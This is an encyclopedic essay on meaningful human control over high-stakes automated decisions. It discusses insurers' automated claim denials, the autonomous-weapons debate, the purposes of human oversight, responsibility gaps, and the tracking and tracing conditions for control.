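# Meaningful human control over high-stakes automated decisions

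## Automated decisions, human roles and the origin of the term

Meaningful human control is control good enough that a system's behaviour responds to human reasons and people can fairly bear responsibility for it. A British campaign group brought the term into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers have since applied it to self-driving cars, medical software, hiring tools and other systems that make or support decisions about people. The word "meaningful" excludes a weaker arrangement that is easy to set up, in which a person has formal authority over an automated system, and may even approve everything it produces, but lacks the means to understand it, change it or answer for what it does.

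For example, Cigna, a large American health insurer, runs some claims through its PxDx software. Former employees told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that an algorithm compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that the company accepts for that diagnosis, and flags mismatches. Company doctors then sign off the denials in batches, without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took ten seconds. The plaintiffs in a 2023 California lawsuit allege a somewhat slower pace. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, they claim that Cigna rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each (roughly a hundred hours of doctors' time in total).

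Cigna defends PxDx as a standard review, similar to what other insurers do. It told CBS News that the review happens after treatment and "does not result in any denials of care". That may well be true, but some patients say it left them with bills they had expected their plan to cover. The dispute is still in court, and for now the figures are allegations and recollections. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal judge to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members.

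If the former employees are right, it is hard to say who refused any given claim, because several people contributed to the refusal but nobody judged the claim itself. By their account, the doctor signed the denial without seeing the record. The mismatch was found by an algorithm, which cannot be held accountable by a patient or a court. Someone at the company must have drawn up the list of acceptable tests, presumably with no individual patient in mind, and someone in management chose to have the work done in batches.

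Insurers usually reply that a human makes the decision. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* quotes Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who calls this technically true. She says the software does not issue denials but determines which requests a clinician examines and which are approved automatically. Her firm has a stake in the dispute, and she does not go as far as accusing the clinicians of bias. Still, a reviewer who sees only the requests that the software has flagged starts each one with some reason to think it should be denied.

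Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, has given a similar assurance about its WISeR pilot. Since January 2026, the pilot has used AI in six states to help decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. According to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), the agency in charge states that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. The assurance does not cover how long clinicians have to make each determination or how often they overrule the software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued for records on the pilot's design, safeguards and performance.

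### In, on and out of the loop

Strictly, an automated decision is one that a system makes and puts into effect without a person judging the case. Decision support software gives a person a score, forecast or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. The two can be hard to tell apart. UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool, which is nominally decision support, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and forecasts how many days of care that patient should need. But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. The newsletter campaigns against insurers' practices and draws heavily on one side of a lawsuit, but if the detail is correct, the forecast was in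 effect the decision.

Both insurers' systems are used for high-stakes decisions, meaning decisions that can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, income, rights or safety. Engineers and lawyers commonly describe a person's role in such decisions by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out.

A human in the loop, such as one of Cigna's doctors, must approve each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. Navies and armies have worked this way for decades. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) count at least 30 countries with automatic defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. These attacks leave too little time for a person to approve each shot, so people decide when to switch the system on and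 what it may fire at, then supervise it and can turn it off. When the human is out of the loop, nobody approves the output or watches with the power to stop it.

These labels fit a single step better than a whole process. According to Sutter, an insurer may approve simple requests with no physician involved and send the rest to a clinician, so the human is out of the loop for some patients and in the loop for others.

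A person in the loop could catch an error, but whether they do depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed. A reviewer may act on a wrong recommendation, or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. This bias can get worse when the machine performs well, because a reviewer who has checked two hundred sound recommendations has some reason to skim the next. Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that worries about over-reliance arise once a system's accuracy surpasses human experience.

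Automation bias alone, however, does not explain the Cigna case. People show this bias when they follow a computer's output over their own judgement or other evidence that should have prevailed. A doctor who has not opened the patient's record has neither, and training that doctor to be more sceptical of computers would change little if the batches kept arriving at the same speed.

### The single scale of automation

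The loop vocabulary fits an older way of thinking, which treats control as a single scale from human to machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the classic ten-level version in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the first level, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At the next few, the computer lists options and then recommends one. At level five, it carries out its choice if the human approves, and at level six it tells the human in time for a veto. From level seven, it acts first and reports afterwards, and the human has less and less say, until at level ten the computer decides both whether to act and whether to tell the human.

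Each step up the scale moves part of the job from the person to the machine. Anyone who reads the scale as a measure of control will therefore conclude that more automation means less human control, and that restoring control means reducing automation.

The scale is useful for describing who does what, but it is a poor guide to how well they do it. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds and one who spends half an hour on a patient's file before approving the same recommendation both sit at level five. Moving down the scale is not always an improvement either. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that a self-driving car would eliminate drunk driving.

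Later writers have denied that the trade-off is necessary. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that designers can and should combine high autonomy with human control and responsibility. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes combining high automation with high human control the aim of human-centred AI. If the trade-off is unnecessary, the number of tasks left to a person no longer measures control, and another test is needed.

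### From weapons to hiring

The search for that test began with weapons. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, whereas the operator of a remotely piloted drone can do both. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

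In March 2013 a British defence minister promised parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control." Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and waits for a human to authorise the attack. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and described this as legal provided that the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the laws of war.

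The promise and the note are compatible if "human control" can mean that somebody programmed the mission. In *Killer Robots* (April 2013), Article 36 objected that a human always sets some parameters of a mission and that this is plainly not enough. It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The operator and the planners would need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object had been suggested as a target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's likely effects. A person would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

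The phrase spread quickly. In May 2014 it became a major theme when states first met to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Abbink and colleagues give several reasons why it succeeded with governments. Unlike campaigners' calls for a ban, it left room for some autonomy in weapons. People without technical training could also understand it, and it let diplomats put aside the difficult problem of defining "autonomy".

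That flexibility also caused confusion. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks". One delegate might therefore mean control over a weapon system in general, and another might mean control over each strike. The difference matters because a commander could control a system in the general sense by switching it on in the morning.

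Supporters also disagreed about the legal status of the idea. Some took it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they comply with the existing laws of war. Others took it as a separate standard that could make a weapon illegal even if it complied with those laws. States did agree on a guiding principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, remark that the consensus ends there and the content of "meaningful" is unsettled. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that opposition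 from the United States, Russia and Israel left open whether the rules will be binding.

The term has spread beyond the military ahead of diplomatic agreement. Abbink and colleagues apply it to partly automated cars, whose drivers may have too little time to take over; to medical tools that could amplify biases in diagnosis; and to recruitment software that steers the people who use it. None of these systems has to act alone, but as with weapons, the humans involved may have less real influence than their formal role suggests.

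The term "meaningful human control" comes from a 2013 report by Article 36. Some texts credit it instead to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, who themselves cite Article 36 for the principle. Liu and Xu credit the two philosophers in their introduction and Article 36 a few pages later. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed a theory of the principle, built on two conditions they call tracking and tracing, because they thought policymakers and designers lacked a detailed account of what it meant.

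### Why presence is not enough

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, use a thought experiment to show what the term excludes. A person in a room is told to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires the weapon every time, but human control over it is "far from meaningful".

They compare this person with a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too distant to see. The pilot may have only seconds, everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and after launch another computer guides the missile. In both cases a machine gives a signal and a human presses something. According to Horowitz and Scharre, the difference is that the pilot combines the signal with other knowledge, about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether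 this attack is lawful and appropriate. Roff and Moyes (2016) make a similar distinction in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, where they say that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not human control in any substantive sense.

The pilot example is less secure than the button example. Horowitz and Scharre argue that no definition will win acceptance if it rules out weapons that armies already use without controversy, so they assume that today's pilots have meaningful control and identify what those pilots have in common. A critic could reply that some accepted practices fall short. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of campaigning experts, came close to saying so in 2014 when it demanded that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off an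 attack. Horowitz and Scharre answer that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They prefer Article 36's standard of "adequate" information, which they take to mean enough to judge whether the attack is lawful.

Horowitz and Scharre also disagree with those who want a human decision at every attack. The crews of automatic missile defences do not press a button for each target, but Horowitz and Scharre still count their control as meaningful, because trained people who know the system's limits chose when to use it and can shut it down. If they are right, having a person at the moment of decision is not sufficient for control and not always necessary. The claim that it is not sufficient is much better supported, because the light-bulb case establishes it without any assumption about which weapons are acceptable.

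Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain how someone can be present without being in control. The person may influence only one part of the process when another part matters more morally, or may have too little information or too few options. Even someone with real causal power may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the system can do. Cigna's doctors, as former colleagues describe them, face the first two obstacles. They could presumably decline to sign, but they did not see the record that would give them a reason to, and the list of acceptable tests was fixed before the claim reached them. A doctor who reads the file, knows what the algorithm compares and has the time and authority to overrule it has more control from the same position in the loop. What must an organisation provide, besides a person's presence, to make that control meaningful?

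## What human control is for

The reason for involving a human determines what an organisation must provide, but policies often omit that reason. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic complains that most proposals for managing the risks of AI weapons rely heavily on "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment", although people can exert such control in various ways. PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works, reports that she wants policymakers to state why they want humans involved, what kind of involvement they want and exactly what their policies govern.

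### Five purposes

Davidovic distinguishes five purposes that human control over automated decisions can serve. The most familiar is safety and precision. A person can catch mistakes if people are better at some part of the task, if the context is hard to model or if conditions change unexpectedly. When safety is the aim, experiments should determine where a person is most useful, which might be in making the final decision, in supervising the system or only in deciding whether to use it at all. If the person adds more errors than they remove, there is no safety reason to keep them.

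Another purpose is responsibility and accountability, which Davidovic treats as separate. Accountability may require only that people can find out why a decision went the way it did, so they can judge whether the reasons were fair or lawful. Software that explains individual outputs may sometimes be enough. Responsibility needs a human, because nobody can yet meaningfully hold a machine responsible. An organisation has more freedom about where to place this person than when the purpose is safety, and even an arbitrary assignment may be enough if it is clear. The law can go further and make a system's owner strictly liable, meaning liable even when not at fault.

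Some arguments for human control appeal to morality or dignity and do not depend on results. Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a machine cannot reason morally, so its decision alone can never justify killing someone. Others argue that being killed by a machine's decision violates a person's dignity, even if a soldier would have chosen the same target. On most accounts of dignity, a human must then make the final decision to kill. People might raise the same objection to software that decides about end-of-life care or social services, even if it is as accurate as a doctor or an official.

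The dignity argument is hardest to defend when the machine performs better. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer bystanders than soldiers do, requiring a human to make the final decision would mean more deaths, and a defender of dignity has to say that the loss is worth it. Some writers argue instead that refusing to use such weapons would be unethical. It is also unclear how much respect a human shows people he never sees, as when a fighter pilot fires at a distant aircraft. A defender can answer that somebody at least decided to kill and has to live with that decision. That seems right, but it makes dignity depend on a person having judged the case, which a doctor who signs a batch of denials without reading them has not done.

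Democratic engagement and consent concern the people a system affects. In parole decisions, for example, a tool that predicts reoffending should make few false alarms, and make them equally often across racial groups. Prisoners may also need enough information to challenge their scores, however accurate the tool is. Davidovic counts this ability to question a decision as a form of human control.

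The last purpose she gives is institutional stability. Sometimes a human is useful for appearance, because people trust an institution more if they believe a person is in charge.

These purposes can diverge widely. Suppose a hospital has fewer ventilators than patients who need them and buys software that ranks the patients by how much they are likely to benefit.

| Purpose | Where the person belongs | What someone must explain |
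|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever trials show the fewest avoidable deaths, perhaps only in deciding when to use the software | The common ways the ranking goes wrong, and when to distrust it |
| Responsibility and accountability | In a post that the hospital names in advance, such as the medical director who adopts the ranking | Enough about the software to justify relying on it |
| Morality and dignity | At the bedside, where a doctor makes the final decision | The considerations that bear on this patient, in terms a doctor can weigh |
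| Democratic engagement and consent | Among patients and the public, who help to set the criteria and can appeal | The criteria in plain language, and how they applied to this patient |
| Institutional stability | Wherever patients and families will see them | Whatever keeps up their trust |

The hospital could try to serve several purposes at once, but they can conflict. Giving a doctor at the bedside the final say serves dignity, but if doctors tend to make worse decisions when they overrule the ranking, more patients die. The medical director may be the clearest person to hold responsible but may never meet a patient. The case also somewhat weakens the common complaint that nobody can fully explain a machine-learning system, because doctors and families don't need a complete explanation for these purposes. A doctor concerned with safety may mainly need to know when to ignore the ranking,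 and a family that wants to appeal needs to know which criteria counted against their relative.

### When control is only for show

Davidovic uses self-driving cars as an example of institutional stability. A company might keep a human as a back-up even if this made no statistical difference to safety, because pedestrians and the public would trust the car more. She leaves open whether that is a good reason.

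A human back-up who does nothing does not provide meaningful control, but there might still be a reason to have one. If people refuse to use a system that would save lives unless they see a human beside it, that person's presence could save lives by persuading them to use it.

But this works only while people believe the human does something. If they learn the truth, they may also stop trusting human checks that are real. In the meantime, their belief does harm, because a patient who thinks a doctor has read the file has less reason to appeal, and a regulator who thinks so has less reason to inspect. When an insurer assures the public that clinicians decide every denial, it matters a good deal whether clinicians actually review the cases or the public is only told that they do.

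An organisation can make real control visible without deceiving anyone. Courts, for example, sit in public partly so that people can see how judges reach their decisions. An organisation can also be open about a person's limited role, as when a railway puts an attendant on a driverless train to reassure passengers but does not claim that the attendant is driving. A mere appearance of control, however, depends on letting people believe in a check that nobody makes. That is hard to justify outside an emergency, and insurance claims and parole hearings are not emergencies.

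### Which human, and control over what

An organisation may know why it wants a person involved and still not know who that should be or what they should control. The philosopher Scott Robbins examines the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word to show how many answers are possible.

"Meaningful" can refer to whether the human is able to supervise the system. Robbins points out that he is a capable adult but would be useless at supervising software that reads X-rays. Uber applied a similar standard when it tested self-driving cars by requiring applicants for the driver's seat to pass driving tests and then complete three weeks of training.

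More often, "meaningful" describes the control, which even a qualified person with plenty of time may lack. The United States revoked the architect Eyal Weizman's permission to travel without a visa after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. The official handling the case told Weizman that he did not know why the algorithm had flagged him, and that finding out would require fifteen years of detailed travel history.

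On a third reading, people should keep control over the things that are meaningful in life, such as what counts as a good job candidate or a good film. Robbins grants that a machine may apply a bank's lending rules more consistently than a tired loan officer. He worries about a machine that works out its own rules from past loans, in a form nobody can inspect, because the bank has then let the machine decide what makes someone deserve credit. This broadens the dignity argument, since a human may make every final decision and still apply standards that no human chose.

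The "human" in "human control" can be the designer, the operator, the government or the person on the receiving end. The debate about weapons has concentrated on operators, but they can object to a weapon only after someone has built it. Designers can refuse to build it, and governments can ban it, as the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI. People on the receiving end also need some control. Robbins describes how, when he cycles through a city, he looks drivers in the eye to make sure they have seen him and changes course if they have not, but he cannot do that with an algorithm.

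Finally, one thing a person can control is the training data. Robbins cites software for detecting skin cancer that performed very poorly on darker skin. Among 2,436 training images with a recorded skin colour, only 10 showed darker skin. A doctor who knows this can give the result less weight for a dark-skinned patient, and so has more control without changing their place in the loop.

Another answer is that humans should control the inputs to a decision. An employer may not ask a woman at interview whether she plans to have children, but a hiring tool that reads her social media posts may detect her plans anyway. The inputs that reach the human also matter. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Davidovic warns that armed forces' use of agents built on language models to combine and analyse intelligence could damage human judgement in targeting, perhaps beyond repair.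 An officer who approves a strike based on such an analysis is judging a situation that software has already interpreted.

Most rules about human control concern outputs, and some outputs are very hard to check. If a parole board refuses to release a prisoner because software rated him "high risk", nobody will learn whether he would have reoffended. A reviewer could therefore check such ratings for years without finding out which were wrong.

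### The responsibility gap

Much of the case for control as a means to responsibility rests on a fear that automated systems will cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, turned this fear into an argument. Its steps are roughly these:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts, been able to decide freely and had suitable alternatives.
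2. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can predict or control everything it does.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm it causes.
4. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

The first step of Matthias's argument comes from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call the relevant kind of control "guidance control". He argues that everyday practice already follows it. A device's maker passes control to the user by explaining in the manual what the device will do. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

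He supports the second step with a history of programming. A traditional programmer writes each instruction and can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores information as a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to test it to infer what it has learned. With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, the machine may keep learning after delivery. Its makers then have to allow errors, because the machine learns by making them.

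Matthias imagines a lift of this kind that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to a business. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings in response to traffic in the building. Proof that the lift will eventually reach its best performance would not help, because it would not account for the error on that day. A human expert cannot always check the machine, either. Matthias also describes software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available, nobody would need the software. He concludes that society cannot realistically give up such machines and must find a way to deal with the gap in morality and law.

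### Do makers and users really lose control?

The lung cancer example supports Matthias less than he suggests. The programmers designed the software to make missed cancers very unlikely, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias says they are not responsible for a false alarm, since they did the best they could and everyone knew the software's limits. But they chose that balance of errors knowing roughly what it would mean for patients. They knew that some patients would get false alarms, even if they could not predict which ones, and a patient can reasonably ask them to defend that choice.

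In a footnote, Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". It looks like the same point if the question is who should answer for the harm.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, base a general reply on indirect responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash once it begins, but we still blame the driver for getting into the car. Similarly, an autonomous machine may have no operator to blame directly, but its engineers, manufacturers or regulators can be indirectly to blame for letting it onto the road in that condition. People who set up a machine to escape blame are also indirectly to blame. They add that sometimes nobody is to blame because the harm was an accident. Matthias accepts this for simpler machines. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled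 Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, he thinks society should bear the cost.

The argument also fits some systems better than others, because Matthias was writing about machines that learn, especially those that keep learning in use. Cigna's software, as the former employees describe it, works from a list that a person could read. If nobody answers for its denials, the reason is probably how the company divided the work, not machine learning.

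### Is it a gap if nobody is to blame?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's reasoning in two cases. If we can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If we cannot, and blaming the machine would also be inappropriate, there is still no gap, because the demand that someone be responsible is mistaken.

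Tigard's argument works better for blame than for other kinds of responsibility. Danaher describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that lists five gaps. After a harm, there may be nobody to explain it in public, nobody to blame, or nobody to pay damages. Before any harm, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody willing to take responsibility for what the machine does. A family that has lost someone may be wrong to demand someone to blame and still be right to demand an explanation and compensation. Matthias deliberately doesn't separate moral from legal responsibility for most of his paper. This makes his conclusion look broader than it is, because a legislature can make a company pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

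Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. It follows that blame cannot be fitting when it is impossible.

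Their argument is valid, but it depends on the definition. Matthias said that nobody in these cases had enough control to assume responsibility, and that our usual ways of assigning it therefore conflict with our sense of justice. He did not say that blame was fitting, so his view involves no contradiction.

Their positive proposal is more useful than the incoherence argument and does not depend on it. They suggest that the real problem is a "control gap", in which an agent has less control than it morally should have or, if it is a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons, less than it should imitate. Such a gap exposes other people to unacceptable risks. The people who design, make and regulate the machine have a duty to close it, and meaningful human control is one way to do so, alongside safety engineering and social control. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*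 (2025) also proposes splitting the old concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

This change of subject has a practical advantage, because a hospital can look for a control gap before it switches the software on, whereas the question of whether anyone is responsible usually becomes pressing after someone has been hurt. The question of responsibility still remains. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set aside the difficulty of finding out who was at fault in a complicated system as a separate, epistemic problem, but for a patient with a bill to pay, being unable to find the responsible person may be much the same as no one being responsible.

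### Could a gap be welcome?

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps can exist and argues that we should welcome some of them. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, may choose as well as anyone could and still feel for years that she failed the patient she didn't save.

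People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by accepting the burden of responsibility, or by handing the choice to someone else. Handing it over usually moves the distress to another person. Danaher mentions Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that others do not have to. As far as anyone knows, today's machines feel no distress, so a machine could make the choice and spare everyone the distress, but only if we do not then trace the responsibility back to a human.

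Danaher's argument conflicts directly with the argument from dignity in the case of the hospital short of ventilators. Danaher's argument is a reason to spare the doctor the burden of choosing who gets a ventilator, but under the argument from dignity, the doctor should be there so that somebody bears that burden.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people keep their responsibility when they delegate. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless whatever comes of it, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute over a field. He adds that nobody should be blamed for the outcome of a truly tragic choice in the first place.

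I find this convincing about blame for the outcome, but it leaves much of the responsibility in place. Danaher says that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable, and only after asking openly whether the choice really is tragic. Somebody has to make those judgements and could make them badly. Organisations may also be tempted to misuse the label. An insurer, for example, could describe every refusal as a tragic choice about limited money. Danaher recognises this danger, which other writers call agency laundering, where an organisation obscures its own part in an outcome by delegating the decision to a machine. His remedies are scrutiny before anyone delegates, and social insurance funds that pay for unexpected harm. I think the argument supports only the narrow claim that in a real dilemma, with a system that people have good reason to trust, it may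 be better if nobody takes the blame for which patient lost.

### Blame without control

The search for someone to blame can also end with the wrong person. Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, the human user absorbs the blame and protects the companies that designed and control the technology.

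Elish's idea applies to partly automated cars. Tesla tells drivers using its Autopilot feature to stay fully attentive, keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any moment. In research that Robbins cites, drivers needed 8 to 15 seconds on average to grasp the situation after a signal to take over. A driver who had watched the road throughout would presumably be faster, but it is hard to keep watching while the car drives. If the car gives two seconds' warning and crashes, the driver has broken the instructions and may have had no realistic chance of following them.

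An organisation worried about a responsibility gap may therefore make things worse by merely naming a responsible person. Matthias's first premise, which most of his critics share in some form, is that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they have knowledge and real alternatives. A job title provides neither, just as signing a denial doesn't teach a doctor anything more about the patient.

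The best argument for naming someone as responsible is that it changes incentives. People who expect to answer for a result have a reason to demand better information, more time and the power to refuse. But this helps only if they are in a position to insist, which is one reason not to hold people responsible for more than they have authority over. A medical director who can stop the batches may well do so if she is liable for wrongful denials, but a doctor whom the company can replace next week has much less chance of acting on the same incentive.

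## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

If people can fairly be held responsible only when they have knowledge and real alternatives, an organisation needs to know how much of each is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer an answer for systems in which software makes many of the decisions, starting from a theory of responsibility that was not about machines.

### Guidance control

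The theory is part of an old dispute about free will. Every human action has causes, many of them outside the person's control, and some philosophers conclude that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Compatibilists think a person can be responsible for an action that has a full causal explanation, as long as the causes are of the right kind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the general dispute, but compatibilism suits their purpose. If responsibility depended on a uniquely human power to escape causation, handing a decision to a machine might immediately end human responsibility for it.

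Fischer and Ravizza, whose work Matthias also used, are compatibilists. On their account, a person has guidance control over an action when the process that led to it (the "mechanism") responds to reasons and is the person's own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if it lets the person recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a broad enough range of circumstances. For example, someone with severe agoraphobia sees a stranger in trouble in the street. She knows she ought to help and could do so safely, but the phobia keeps her indoors. She would stay in no matter how good the reason to go out, so she does not control her staying in. Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness, because a person who sees a good reason and ignores it out of selfishness is still to blame.

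To own a mechanism, a person must have taken responsibility for it. This means seeing that their decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame them for the effects, and having evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot control how it lands, but they are still responsible for the result because they knowingly relied on chance. A victim of brainwashing may respond very well to reasons, but they do not own the mechanism because the reasons are somebody else's.

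### From one mind to a system

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that many philosophers and cognitive scientists now think the mind extends into the body and the tools people use. On that view, a weapon or a diagnostic program can be part of the mechanism through which a person acts, and we can ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons and whose it is.

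The arrangement may be large. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) say that the arrangement for a self-driving car includes the driver, the vehicle, the surrounding traffic, and the social, legal and political institutions that govern the road. They want every part to respond to reasons, including the people, who may need training.

This extension makes it harder to determine whose reasons matter and who owns the mechanism. Both are usually clear in the original theory, which concerns a single mind. A hospital's triage software, for example, has programmers, buyers, users and regulators, who may want different things from it.

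### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of responsiveness to reasons on the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and reasonable belief can fall short of knowledge. In their example, you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and go to the kitchen when Federer is close to winning. Rain stops play, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You come back, see him serving for the match, turn off the television and conclude that he is the champion. Play later resumes and he wins. Your belief is true, but you would have held it even if he had lost, so it is not knowledge.

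Nozick therefore requires the belief to follow the truth in situations that did not occur as well as in the one that did. For a claim P and a method M of finding out whether P is true, this gives two conditionals:

1. If P were false and someone used M, M would not report P.
2. If P were true and someone used M, M would report P.

In the military case, P might be "there are children at the target", and M would be the system the commander relies on to find out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for fallible systems that work with probabilities, and accept that people will have to set a threshold of reliability for each purpose.

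A system can have an excellent record and still fail by relying on the wrong features. Suppose a program is trained on labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies, and it then classifies new photographs without a mistake. The program has learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in the photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not.

Let P be "this animal is a wolf". If the program were shown a husky in the snow, P would be false but the program would still report a wolf, which breaks the first conditional. If it were shown a wolf on grass, P would be true but the program would presumably report a husky, which breaks the second. Its accuracy depended on a coincidence between animal and background in the photographs. Testing it on more photographs of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Testers would need photographs of huskies in snow or wolves on grass.

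Tracking requires a system both to get the facts right and to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on the use of robot swarms in emergencies, calls these requirements world-tracking and reason-tracking. A drone that could always tell children from soldiers but attacked both would have world-tracking without reason-tracking. Errors about the facts usually also prevent a system from responding properly to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the story of a British naval defence system in the Falklands War that classed an incoming Exocet missile, fired by Argentina, as friendly because Britain's French allies used the same type. The commanders wanted to stop enemy missiles, but the system responded to the make of the missile.

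The Cigna software, as former employees describe it, does badly by this standard. If a patient's record contained an excellent reason for an unusual test, that reason would reach neither the algorithm nor the doctor signing the batch, so the denial would be the same whether or not the patient needed the test. Cigna could perhaps show that most of the denied claims were in fact unjustified, but the denials would still not have depended on what each patient needed.

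### Tracing

The ownership condition becomes tracing. Philosophers already used tracing for cases such as drunk driving, where responsibility for the crash traces back to the driver's earlier choice to drink before driving. Responsibility can also trace back to someone else, such as a person who tampered with the brakes or slipped a drug into the driver's tea.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have to extend tracing to cases with many people and some intelligent machinery, and they use the example of an airline pilot. Modern aircraft carry collision avoidance systems that coordinate with nearby aircraft to steer them apart. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system but can override it, for example when the pilot of the other plane is obviously overriding their own system. Before flying, the pilot should check, or have somebody else check, that the aircraft will allow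 them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and then cannot prevent a collision is in much the same position as the drunk driver.

But no pilot can check everything. Pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff, and if one of these people fails to do their job, the responsibility may lie with that person and not with the pilot. Designers also have a duty to the pilot not to make these checks impossible or unduly difficult. An insurer that gives its doctors batches of denials without records arguably fails in a similar duty.

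The tracing condition requires that at least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

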